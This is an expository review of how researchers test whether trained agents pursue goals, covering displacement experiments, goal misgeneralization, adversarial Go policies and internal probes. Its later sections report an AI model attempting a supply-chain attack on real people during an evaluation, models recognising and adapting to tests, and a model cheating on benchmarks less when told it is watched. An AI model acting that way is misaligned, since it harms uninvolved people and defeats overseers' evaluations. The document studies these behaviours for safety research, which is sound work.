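Such machines are common. If a machine has many states and two actions, and each action sends each state to a randomly chosen state, the machine almost certainly has a reset word. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) reports experiments in which the average length of the shortest reset word grew roughly as the square root of the number of states, so a machine with a hundred times as many states needs a word only about ten times as long on average.

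Mazes also have reset words, which matters because real environments aren't random machines. In *Tilt Automata*, Fekete, Friemel and colleagues (2026) study how to gather scattered drug-carrying particles when the same external force moves all of them at once. They point out that this is equivalent to bringing one robot from an unknown position to a known one. In their main model, each particle slides until it hits a wall. The moves up, left, down, left, up gather the particles from every tile in one small region, but some regions have no such sequence. Earlier researchers had shown that a gathering sequence always exists when each move is a single step, as in most grid mazes for testing AI agents.

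Once a list of moves has brought the agent to the same cell from every start, a few more moves can take it from there to any chosen square. Every connected maze of this kind therefore has a fixed list of moves that reaches the goal square from every open cell, so reaching the goal from everywhere doesn't prove that an agent can see where it is.

Recovering from a shove doesn't prove goal-directedness either. Fekete and colleagues note that a sequence of moves that gathers particles from every tile still does so if other moves come first, since those moves only change where the particles start. An agent that keeps repeating such a sequence will therefore recover from a shove if it has time for one complete run afterwards. The delivery robot that hits a wall after one push has a separate sequence for each starting point, but a robot with one sufficiently long sequence for all of them might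 pass.

Such lists tend to be long, so a strict step limit helps. Arghal and colleagues allowed their language model one and a half times the number of moves in the shortest path, which would usually be too few for a list that had to work from every starting point. In a small environment, the limit may not help. The corridor's reset word is "right" four times, which fits within the limit from every cell.

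### Replaying the actions

The replay checks for this kind of convergence. The tester records the policy's actions from one start and plays them back without feedback from all the others. If the replay reaches the end state as often as the policy does, the policy's success is no evidence that it uses information about its position.

The success rate of playback depends on which recording is used. Either of the two corridor policies produces four right steps from cell 0, three from cell 1, two from cell 2 and one from cell 3. When each recording is played back from all four cells, the four-step recording succeeds from all four, the three-step from three, the two-step from two and the one-step from one. That is 10 successes out of 16, or 62.5%. Although the recording from cell 0 succeeds every time, the average makes sensing look important when compared with the policies' 100%. The tester should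 therefore look at the best recording as well as the average.

Even if every recording fails from other starts, a fixed list that nobody recorded might still work, and in a small environment the tester can check. Černý proved that a machine has a reset word if and only if, for every pair of states, some sequence of actions brings the two together. A seven-by-seven maze with no interior walls has 49 cells and so 1,176 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. Finding the shortest reset word is much harder, but the tester only needs to know whether one exists.

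A tester can also build an environment in which no fixed list of actions succeeds from every starting cell. In this version, the corridor is a ring, so a right step from cell 4 leads to cell 0, and the agent has an extra action that leaves it where it is. Each action moves the agent by the same amount from every cell, so two agents that start in different cells and follow the same list stay the same distance apart and cannot both end on the mark. The episode must continue after the agent reaches the mark, because otherwise four right steps would succeed from every cell.

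On this ring, the mark-seeker walks to the mark from all five starts and stays there, while the right-stepper circles forever. Replaying a recorded sequence of moves, however long, from each of the five starts leads to five different cells, so a policy that stops at the mark from every start must be using information about its position.

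## What happens when trained agents are displaced

For years, researchers measured progress in reinforcement learning by how well programs played Atari 2600 games. In nearly all of these games, play started from the same state every time, and the same series of actions always had the same result. A program could therefore score well by memorising a series of actions, without looking at the screen.

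*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It stores the sequences of play it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Other researchers had tried to discourage memorising by varying the start. Some made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, and others started it from positions in recorded human games. But once play begins, the game is as predictable as before, so programs like the Brute still do well. Like the delivery robot, they need only a separate list of moves for each start.

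Machado and colleagues instead proposed *sticky actions*. At each step there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. If each of ten planned actions differs from the one before, the chance that the game carries out all ten on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. They compared the Brute with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that looks at the screen and estimates how much reward each action will lead to:

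| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as the network until the actions became sticky, and then far less.

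A disturbance also has to leave the agent a chance to recover. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, replacing an action with a random one can send even a perfect player off the edge. With sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action, the player can stop a step early to avoid being carried over the edge.

The networks in the sticky-action experiment were also trained with sticky actions, so their scores don't show how a network performs under a kind of disturbance absent from its training.

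### An agent that stands still

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) put trained networks in states that their own policies would not have reached. The networks played Amidar, a game in which the player runs along the lines of a grid and earns reward for each segment it crosses for the first time. Five enemies patrol the grid, and touching one ends the game.

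A different player could have reached some of the new states. To produce these, the researchers let a person or another agent play the first few hundred steps, or forced the agent to take 10 or 20 random actions partway through. To produce states that could never occur in the original game, they built their own version of Amidar, in which they could move the player's starting position, fill in up to four segments beforehand, add a segment, shift an enemy along its path or remove some enemies.

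Small changes to the game made the agent perform much worse. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward to roughly a tenth, even though this left the agent closer to finishing the level. When the researchers filled in segments or moved the player's start, the agent mostly stood still and often crossed no segments before the game ended.

They also trained new agents on each altered version, to see how much reward was available there. With a moved start, such an agent earned 90% as much as the original agent earned in the original game, and with filled segments it earned 77%. The altered games were therefore not much harder, and the original agent's failures came mostly from unfamiliarity. (With enemies removed, even an agent trained for it earned only 14% as much, so a low score in that condition says little about displacement.)

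Outside its basin of attraction, this agent seems to have had no useful behaviour. It stood still, which doesn't look like the pursuit of another goal.

Training the network for longer made it slightly worse in unfamiliar states. Beginning each training game with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the agent's reward from human starts and in the altered games. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation. An agent trained in only a few states may pick up an accidental pattern, such as a background colour that always goes with moving down. Training in more of the states it can reach breaks the pattern, which should help even in states it could never have reached.

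### Moving the object partway through

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) moved the object instead of the agent. They trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as putting a lid on a box and a peg in a hole. The arms received no reward, only an observation of the finished state. They were very unlikely to succeed by luck, because random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task.

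Some arms practised only on the final, hard goal, and others on a range of goals from easy to hard. The researchers then shifted the lid or the peg by up to 5 centimetres along each of three axes (at most about 8.7 centimetres in all), either before the episode or partway through. The arms that had practised only on the hard goal did better in three of the four combinations of task and timing. They coped well with shifts before the episode and less well with shifts partway through.

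Liu, Tang and Eysenbach suspect that the hard goal made the arms explore more widely, so that fewer situations were new to them. But these arms also succeeded more often when nobody moved anything, so part of their advantage may be general skill. A fairer comparison would be the fraction of its undisturbed success rate that each arm kept when it was disturbed.

The arms also reached the same end by different routes. In a task where the arm had to move a block from one bin to another, one training run produced an arm that pushed the block against the wall and flicked it over, and another produced an arm that picked it up and gently dropped it. A third arm used either method, depending on where the block started.

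The researchers also gave an agent an unreachable goal in a maze. It appeared to head for the goal and then got stuck. Its success rate was necessarily zero, but its path still suggested what its goal was.

### Robots that reach for where things used to be

Many newer robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. Many succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, but the tests place objects almost exactly where they were in training.

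In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects further. The success rates of two models, OpenVLA and pi0, fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units. A stronger model, pi0.5, kept some success until about 0.4. The arms went to where the object had been in training. When the researchers took away a bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed on empty air, and when they put alphabet soup in its place, the arm picked up the soup.

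The arm also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. A tester who had only reworded the instruction would have found the model robust, when it was hardly using the instruction. A test should therefore include changes that ought to alter the behaviour as well as changes that ought not to.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that modest changes to the robot arm's starting position or the camera's viewpoint could cut success from 95% to below 30%.

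Training by imitation seems to cause much of the difficulty that trained policies have with displacement. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained one copy of OpenVLA on about 16,000 demonstrations of picking up an object and placing it in a container, and another mainly by reinforcement learning. The two did about equally well in familiar conditions, so general skill alone would not explain a difference under displacement. The copy trained by reinforcement learning did better when the researchers changed the positions of the object and container, changed the arm's starting pose, or moved the object mid-episode.

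When the object was moved mid-episode, the arm trained by imitation continued as if it were still in its old place. The demonstrations probably didn't include such moves, whereas the other arm had experienced a much wider range of positions and angles through trial and error. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) builds on this with a training method that encourages a wider variety of successful routes.

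Newer models have recovered some of the lost performance. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66.0% success on the *LIBERO-Plus* tests that change the arm's starting pose. Its model represents movements relative to the observed scene instead of in fixed coordinates.

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, rearranged the scenes in the LIBERO training demonstrations, placing objects almost anywhere within the robot's reach, and adapted the movements to match. They also gave the policy an explicit list of the objects and their positions. On the *LIBERO-PRO* tests that move objects or change the task, their model averages 0.55, compared with between 0.00 and 0.11 for six earlier models. Part of the gap comes from differences in the instructions the models received. On the changed tasks, pi0.5 averages 0.26 instead of 0.01 if it receives the same instructions as the new model, which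 averages 0.52. In a set of tasks of putting groceries in a basket, the new model still succeeded 86.5% of the time with the target 28 centimetres from its usual place.

Another test gave the policy false object positions by shuffling the list, but left the camera images correct. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This drop is better evidence that the policy uses the objects' positions than the original success rate is, because an arm that replayed memorised movements would not have been affected.

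### A language model in mirrored mazes

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B mazes that allow a milder kind of displacement, in which everything moves but the problem stays equally hard. They generated 300 mazes, ten for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times in each. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in mazes with no interior walls to 66.6% in those with the most.

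Mirroring, rotating or transposing the mazes, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to the success rate or the share of optimal moves (p-values from 0.18 to 0.95), and the estimated effects were small.

A non-significant difference does not prove that the model behaves the same way in both versions, because 300 pairs may be too few to reveal a small difference. To support a claim of sameness, a tester can decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the data rule out anything that large.

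An average can also hide a large bias. Suppose a model always reaches goals on its right but reaches only half of those on its left. Mirroring a maze turns a right-hand goal into a left-hand one, and vice versa. If the original mazes have equal numbers of each, the model's success rate falls from 100% to 50% on one half and rises from 50% to 100% on the other, so the average stays the same. Sorting the mazes by the direction of the goal would reveal the bias.

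The model behaved less consistently when the maze contained something that looked like a goal. In one maze, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key.

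The 75% represents few moves, because only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal. It should also be compared with a baseline, since some wrong moves would approach that square even if it were empty. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the prompt set the main goal but did not fully suppress the older association.

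Small networks called *probes*, trained to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, recovered a blurred map. It showed the positions of the model and the goal roughly correctly but often got the walls wrong. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been optimal on this map. Some of the model's failures may therefore come from a poor picture of the maze rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

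This is suggestive, but the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one. The researchers also did not show that the model uses the map. When they replaced the activity in a single layer with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. It always changed when they replaced the activity in every layer.

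### Holes in a superhuman basin

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo's basin of attraction looks enormous in play against humans, because from ordinary positions it beats them almost whatever they do.

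The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and letting the whole ring be captured. Searching further ahead helps KataGo only somewhat. The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version that did not search, and still won 72% when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

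Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find such a weakness. If KataGo won 10,000 randomly chosen games in a row, a tester could be 95% confident that it loses fewer than about 3 in 10,000 games of that kind. But that bound doesn't cover positions that an opponent brings about on purpose. The adversary found them because it trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, so anything that worked once would keep working.

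Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of closing the hole:

- *Training on examples of the attack.* KataGo's developer added hand-made positions of this kind to its training. The original adversary then never won, but after some further training it won 92% of the time. Another adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.
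- *Repeated attack and defence.* The researchers alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The last adversary still won 42% of games against it, even when the defender searched extensively.
- *A different kind of network.* They trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the original type of network was to blame. An adversary beat it in 78% of games.

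Defending against any one fixed attack was easy, but the next attack was usually another version of the ring. It looked much the same to a human but was different enough to get past the program's defense.

These defeats show that a system can converge reliably from nearly every state and still fail from a few that a determined opponent can reach. A chess player who keeps falling for the same trap is still trying to win, and the defeats likewise don't show that KataGo lacks that goal, in whatever sense it has one.

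### How wide the basins are

The width of a trained agent's basin seems to depend mostly on what varied during training. Starting each game with fifty random moves widened it in Amidar, and rearranged scenes and trial and error widened it for the robot arms. Singh and Kanjilal varied the positions of objects but not their appearance, and their model's weakest result came from a test that changed appearance. Making the part of the model that chooses actions about three times larger raised its overall score only from 0.72 to 0.73.

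A basin can therefore be wide in one direction and narrow in another, so a single figure for its width would be misleading. Varied training does not fully solve the problem, since the Go programs trained on many examples of the ring attack still lost to new versions of it.

The most informative states for testing whether a system has a goal are those just beyond what its training covered, since memorised movements can explain success closer in and incompetence can explain failure further out. The tester should record where the system ends up as well as whether it succeeds, because an arm that always reaches for the spot where the bottle used to stand scores zero but still converges on the same place.

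## Finding out which goal a policy pursues

A robot arm that keeps reaching for the spot where a bottle used to stand is converging on a consistent end state. But nobody could have told from its earlier successes whether its goal was the bottle or the spot, because the bottle had always stood there. Any feature that accompanies the end state in every test fits the behaviour equally well. If there are three such features, the goal could be any one of them, any pair or all three, and another thousand runs of the same kind would not rule out any of these seven possibilities.

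To narrow the list, a tester has to separate the target's features. The main ways are to move the target, remove it, change its value, or put two of its features in different places.

### Moving the target

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The coin was the only source of reward. The levels varied a lot in other ways, so memorising a list of moves would not have worked.

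The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. Unlike the Amidar agent, which lost its competence and stood still when displaced, these agents remained competent but went to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues think this failure might be more dangerous than a loss of competence, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

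An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it by chance. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Lee and McShea's correction for chance gives a score of about 0.08. The trained agent may have scored above zero only because it was better at staying alive.

Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't mainly pursuing the coin, but its goal could still be the end wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore describes its behavior better, though it may have no more of a goal than the right-stepper in the corridor did.

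The network had a second output, the *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides training but doesn't choose actions. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have concluded that it was the wall, which the agent didn't pursue and the researchers didn't reward.

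Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Varying the training levels is easy, but it only works for features the developer has thought of varying.

### Offering two features apart

Sometimes moving the target can't show which goal a policy pursues. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line lay in its path. The agent had apparently learned to look for yellow more than for lines. Its training was consistent with either goal, because the target had always been both yellow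 and a line.

Brown and Young (2026), by contrast, found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape generally mattered more than colour. They trained 108 maze agents, some to reach one object and others to reach two different objects in successive stages, then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The two studies used different objects and different training, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. A tester therefore can't assume that a preference found in one agent will hold in another.

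Training had shown the agents only one goal at a time, so their choices between two objects might have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often an agent picks one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the data. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice for 89.73% of pairs in the remaining quarter, so most of the choices fitted a consistent ranking.

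The ranking also depended on earlier training. Agents kept some attraction to the features of their first target even when the second stage did not reward them. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and each stage of training adjusts those values until the current target is worth a fixed amount.

A simplified version, in which all features are equally easy to learn and the fixed amount is 1, shows what can happen. Suppose an agent starts with all values at 0 and trains on a red cross. Red and cross each rise to 0.5. It then trains on a red diamond, which is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training only has to make up the other 0.5, so red and diamond rise by 0.25 each:

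| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the second stage | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

The agent has just finished training on the red diamond, but it now values the red cross more. A tester who assumed that the latest training sets the goal would misidentify it.

The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. But these networks had only 4.8 million parameters, and we can't assume that the goals of large language models, which also go through several stages of training, combine as predictably.

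### Removing the target, or the network's trace of it

In the simplest maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a larger region at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these networks, whose training region was five squares by five.

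This network went to the cheese in some mazes and passed it by for the corner in others, so it did not have a single goal. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the paths to the two destinations separate. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances between the cheese, the fork and the corner was right 82.4% of the time. Straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall seems to have attracted the agent even when the walk to it was long. A tester who always put the cheese near the fork might have concluded that reaching the cheese was the agent's only goal.

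Mini and colleagues then looked at the activity about halfway through the network, where it has 128 *channels*, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high values marked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

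The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 numbers to a high value at a chosen spot. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is retargeting, as in the two-headed flatworms, but it was only partial, and it worked less well the further the chosen spot was from the route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

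Mini and colleagues also edited the network's internal activity to remove the cheese's influence. They recorded the activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to turn toward the cheese, and often acted as though it weren't there. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to turn toward the cheese. Reversing an edit that suppresses a goal therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen the goal, which is a reason to be careful about calling the difference the goal's "strength".

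Much larger networks can have mixed attractions too, as Arghal and colleagues found with the useless key.

### Changing what the target is worth

An agent may want keys only for what they open. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying.

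Some levels make this preference much easier to see than others. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares levels with 3 keys and 10 chests to levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent that pursues keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that pursues only chests when there are few keys, but when keys outnumber chests, it makes long detours and reaches the chests late.

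Psychologists have long used a test of this sort on animals. *Outcome devaluation*, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used on rats in 1981, asks whether an animal acts because of what it expects to get. As *Investigating habits* describes the procedure, it has three stages:

1. Train a rat to press a lever for food.
2. Pair the food with lithium chloride, which makes the rat feel sick, so that it comes to dislike the food.
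3. Put the rat back with the lever, give it no food, and count how often it presses.

The last stage has to be without food, because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now produces something nasty, and the test would measure this new learning. If the rat presses less, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. Psychologists then call its pressing *goal-directed*. They call it a *habit* if the rat presses as much as before.

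The rat might also press less because it felt unwell or wasn't hungry. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a control for this. Before each test, the researchers let mice fill up on a liquid food, in either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had earned, although they had eaten similar amounts of both, so fullness could not explain the difference.

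Practice can turn an action into a habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which devaluation affected rats after moderate training but not after much longer training. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. A tester therefore can't tell from the length of training whether to expect habitual or goal-directed behaviour.

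*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that an animal acting toward a goal has a representation of that goal in memory, whereas a habit may get the animal to the same goal without such a representation. This use of "goal-directed" is stricter than the one in most equifinality tests.

A habit can pass an equifinality test. In a plus-shaped maze with food at the end of the east arm, a rat that has only learned to turn right will find the food from the south arm but not from the north, so changing the start exposes the habit. But a rat that has learned a separate response to the view from each arm will reach the food from all of them. It will also recover if someone moves it to another arm, because the new view triggers the correct turn, and it can do this without any idea of what lies at the end. *Place vs. Response Learning* points out that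 devaluation can be added to maze tasks for this reason. If the rat keeps running to food it now dislikes, its route is a habit.

A finished policy network might work in the same way, producing a suitable response to each view without representing what the response is for. Devaluation is harder to apply to it, because a network whose weights no longer change can't learn a lower value for coins. The tester has to include the target's value in the network's input. For example, a developer could train an agent in levels where a red sky means that coins are worth nothing, then test it under a red sky in kinds of level it had seen only under a blue sky. With a language model, the tester can say in the prompt that the coin is worthless, though the model may misunderstand or ignore the message.

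An animal or agent that continues a behaviour after the outcome is devalued may be acting from habit, but it may also have another reason. A rat might enjoy pressing levers, and an agent might want keys for their own sake. The test shows only that the devalued outcome wasn't the reason for the behaviour.

### How far behaviour can narrow the candidates

Working backwards from behaviour to the reward that it would maximise is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. There is never just one answer. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any action, so its reward is consistent with anything it does. Changing the units makes no difference to behaviour either. If R(s) is the reward for arriving in state s, then

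R′(s) = αR(s) + c

leads to exactly the same optimal behaviour in every environment, for any positive α and any constant c. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these ambiguities *representational* and argue that they are harmless, except for an agent with constant reward, which no experiment can identify. The ambiguity between coin and wall arises because the two rewards lead to different behaviour only in situations the tester hasn't examined. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental* unidentifiability and show that the right experiments can remove it.

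Their result rests on strong assumptions. The set of states is finite, and the reward depends only on the state. The experimenter chooses a series of environments that share these states, and the agent behaves optimally in every one for the same unknown reward. In the main version, the experimenter also sees what the agent would do in every state, not just the path it takes. If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough to recover the reward as fully as theoretically possible. If only a fixed list of environments is available, some ambiguity may remain, but picking the most informative environment at each step is close to the best strategy.

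An example shows why so few environments can be enough. Suppose the tester knows an agent's favourite state, worth 1, and its least favourite, worth 0, and wants to find the value r of a third state. The tester offers a choice between staying in the third state for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the favourite state with probability p and otherwise to the least favourite. An optimal agent gambles if p is greater than r and stays if p is less. If the tester starts with p = 0.5 and then always sets p to the midpoint of the remaining range, each choice halves the range in which r can lie. After ten choices, the tester knows r to within about 0.001.

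Real policies rarely meet the assumption of optimal behaviour. The CoinRun agent had never seen a gamble, so its response to one would probably reflect its training more than how much it valued coins. Experiments further from the training conditions separate the candidate goals better, but testers can less safely assume that the agent is competent in them.

An agent may also be competent but misinformed. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognise the coin elsewhere. It would then run past a moved coin, just like an agent that only wanted to go right. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, and how reliably those beliefs predict what it will do next. They assume that a *world model*, an internal picture of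 how the environment works, guides the agent's behaviour. From the observed behaviour, they then derive bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit, so no analysis of the same behaviour could improve on them without further assumptions.

A recent incident shows why the difference between goals and beliefs matters. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

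If the model believed this, it made a factual mistake, and the attack is weak evidence about whether it would knowingly harm anyone. But the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked, it answered that an attack would harm real people. So a false belief doesn't seem to fully explain the attacks, unless the model's answers differ from the beliefs it acts on.

### When the agent recognises the test

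Every experiment so far is a test, and the tester can't easily vary that. If an agent can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour fits the goal "behave well when tested" as well as it fits "behave well", just as the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training fitted "move right" as well as "get the coin".

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

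Suppose a tester runs such a model 100 times and sees no bad behaviour, but the model raises the possibility of a test in all but about four runs. If the model hides an unwanted goal whenever it suspects a test, and acts on it in a fifth of the runs where it doesn't, it has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of never acting on the goal in those four runs. If it had suspected no test in any of the 100 runs, the chance would be about 2 in 10 billion. The real loss of evidence could be smaller, because a model can consider that something might be a test without deciding that it is. It could also be larger, because a model may suspect a test without writing this down.

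Staged perturbations are especially easy to recognise, because objects rarely jump ten centimetres by themselves and few real offices have a locked door with an unguarded key beside it. The manipulations that best distinguish two goals also tend to be the strangest, so using them may make an experiment less informative if the agent suspects a test.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction if it was incorrect.

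In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found what seems to be the opposite. One added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour sharply reduced cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 but barely affected the previous version. The line also hinted at what was being measured, so the two findings may be consistent. If so, the tester needs to know both whether the model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for.

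When a model suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour loses more value as evidence than its bad behaviour does. A model trying to look harmless has a reason to behave well in a suspected test, but no obvious reason to behave badly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such reasoning can be wrong, as when Mythos 5 reasoned that its real targets were simulated.

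A tester can also look for disturbances that nobody staged. Agents run into warnings, restrictions and blocked routes in ordinary use, and Hsu and Arnesen drew on situations like these for their comparison. The agent then has less reason to suspect a test, but the tester can't choose which disturbances occur or when, and the coin may stay at the right-hand end for years.

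## Tests based on prediction, causal structure and internal representations

A convergence test scores a system by where it ends up, so a robot that steers correctly but has slipping wheels fails, while a marble passes. Researchers have proposed tests based on other evidence: how well a goal predicts each action, whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects, how its performance compares with its abilities, or what an experimenter finds inside the network.

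### Agent or device

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat something as an agent with beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behavior well. He called this the *intentional stance*. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which we can't explain by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. An observer works out how probable the observed actions are under a mixture of device rules, D, and under a mixture of possible goals, A. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

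P(agent | actions) = A/(A + D)

In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the kind of square in front of them and to their own last move. The possible agents headed for a balloon but sometimes made mistakes. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of A and D, so the lower number marks the better explanation:

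| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The straight path favours "agent" by about 940 to 1, and the roundabout path by almost 100,000 to 1. The roundabout path was much less efficient, but it was longer and so supplied more evidence. It would have failed a convergence test with a tight step limit.

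The triangle that switched balloons would also confuse a tester who recorded only its final position. It counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change partway through. With a fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation.

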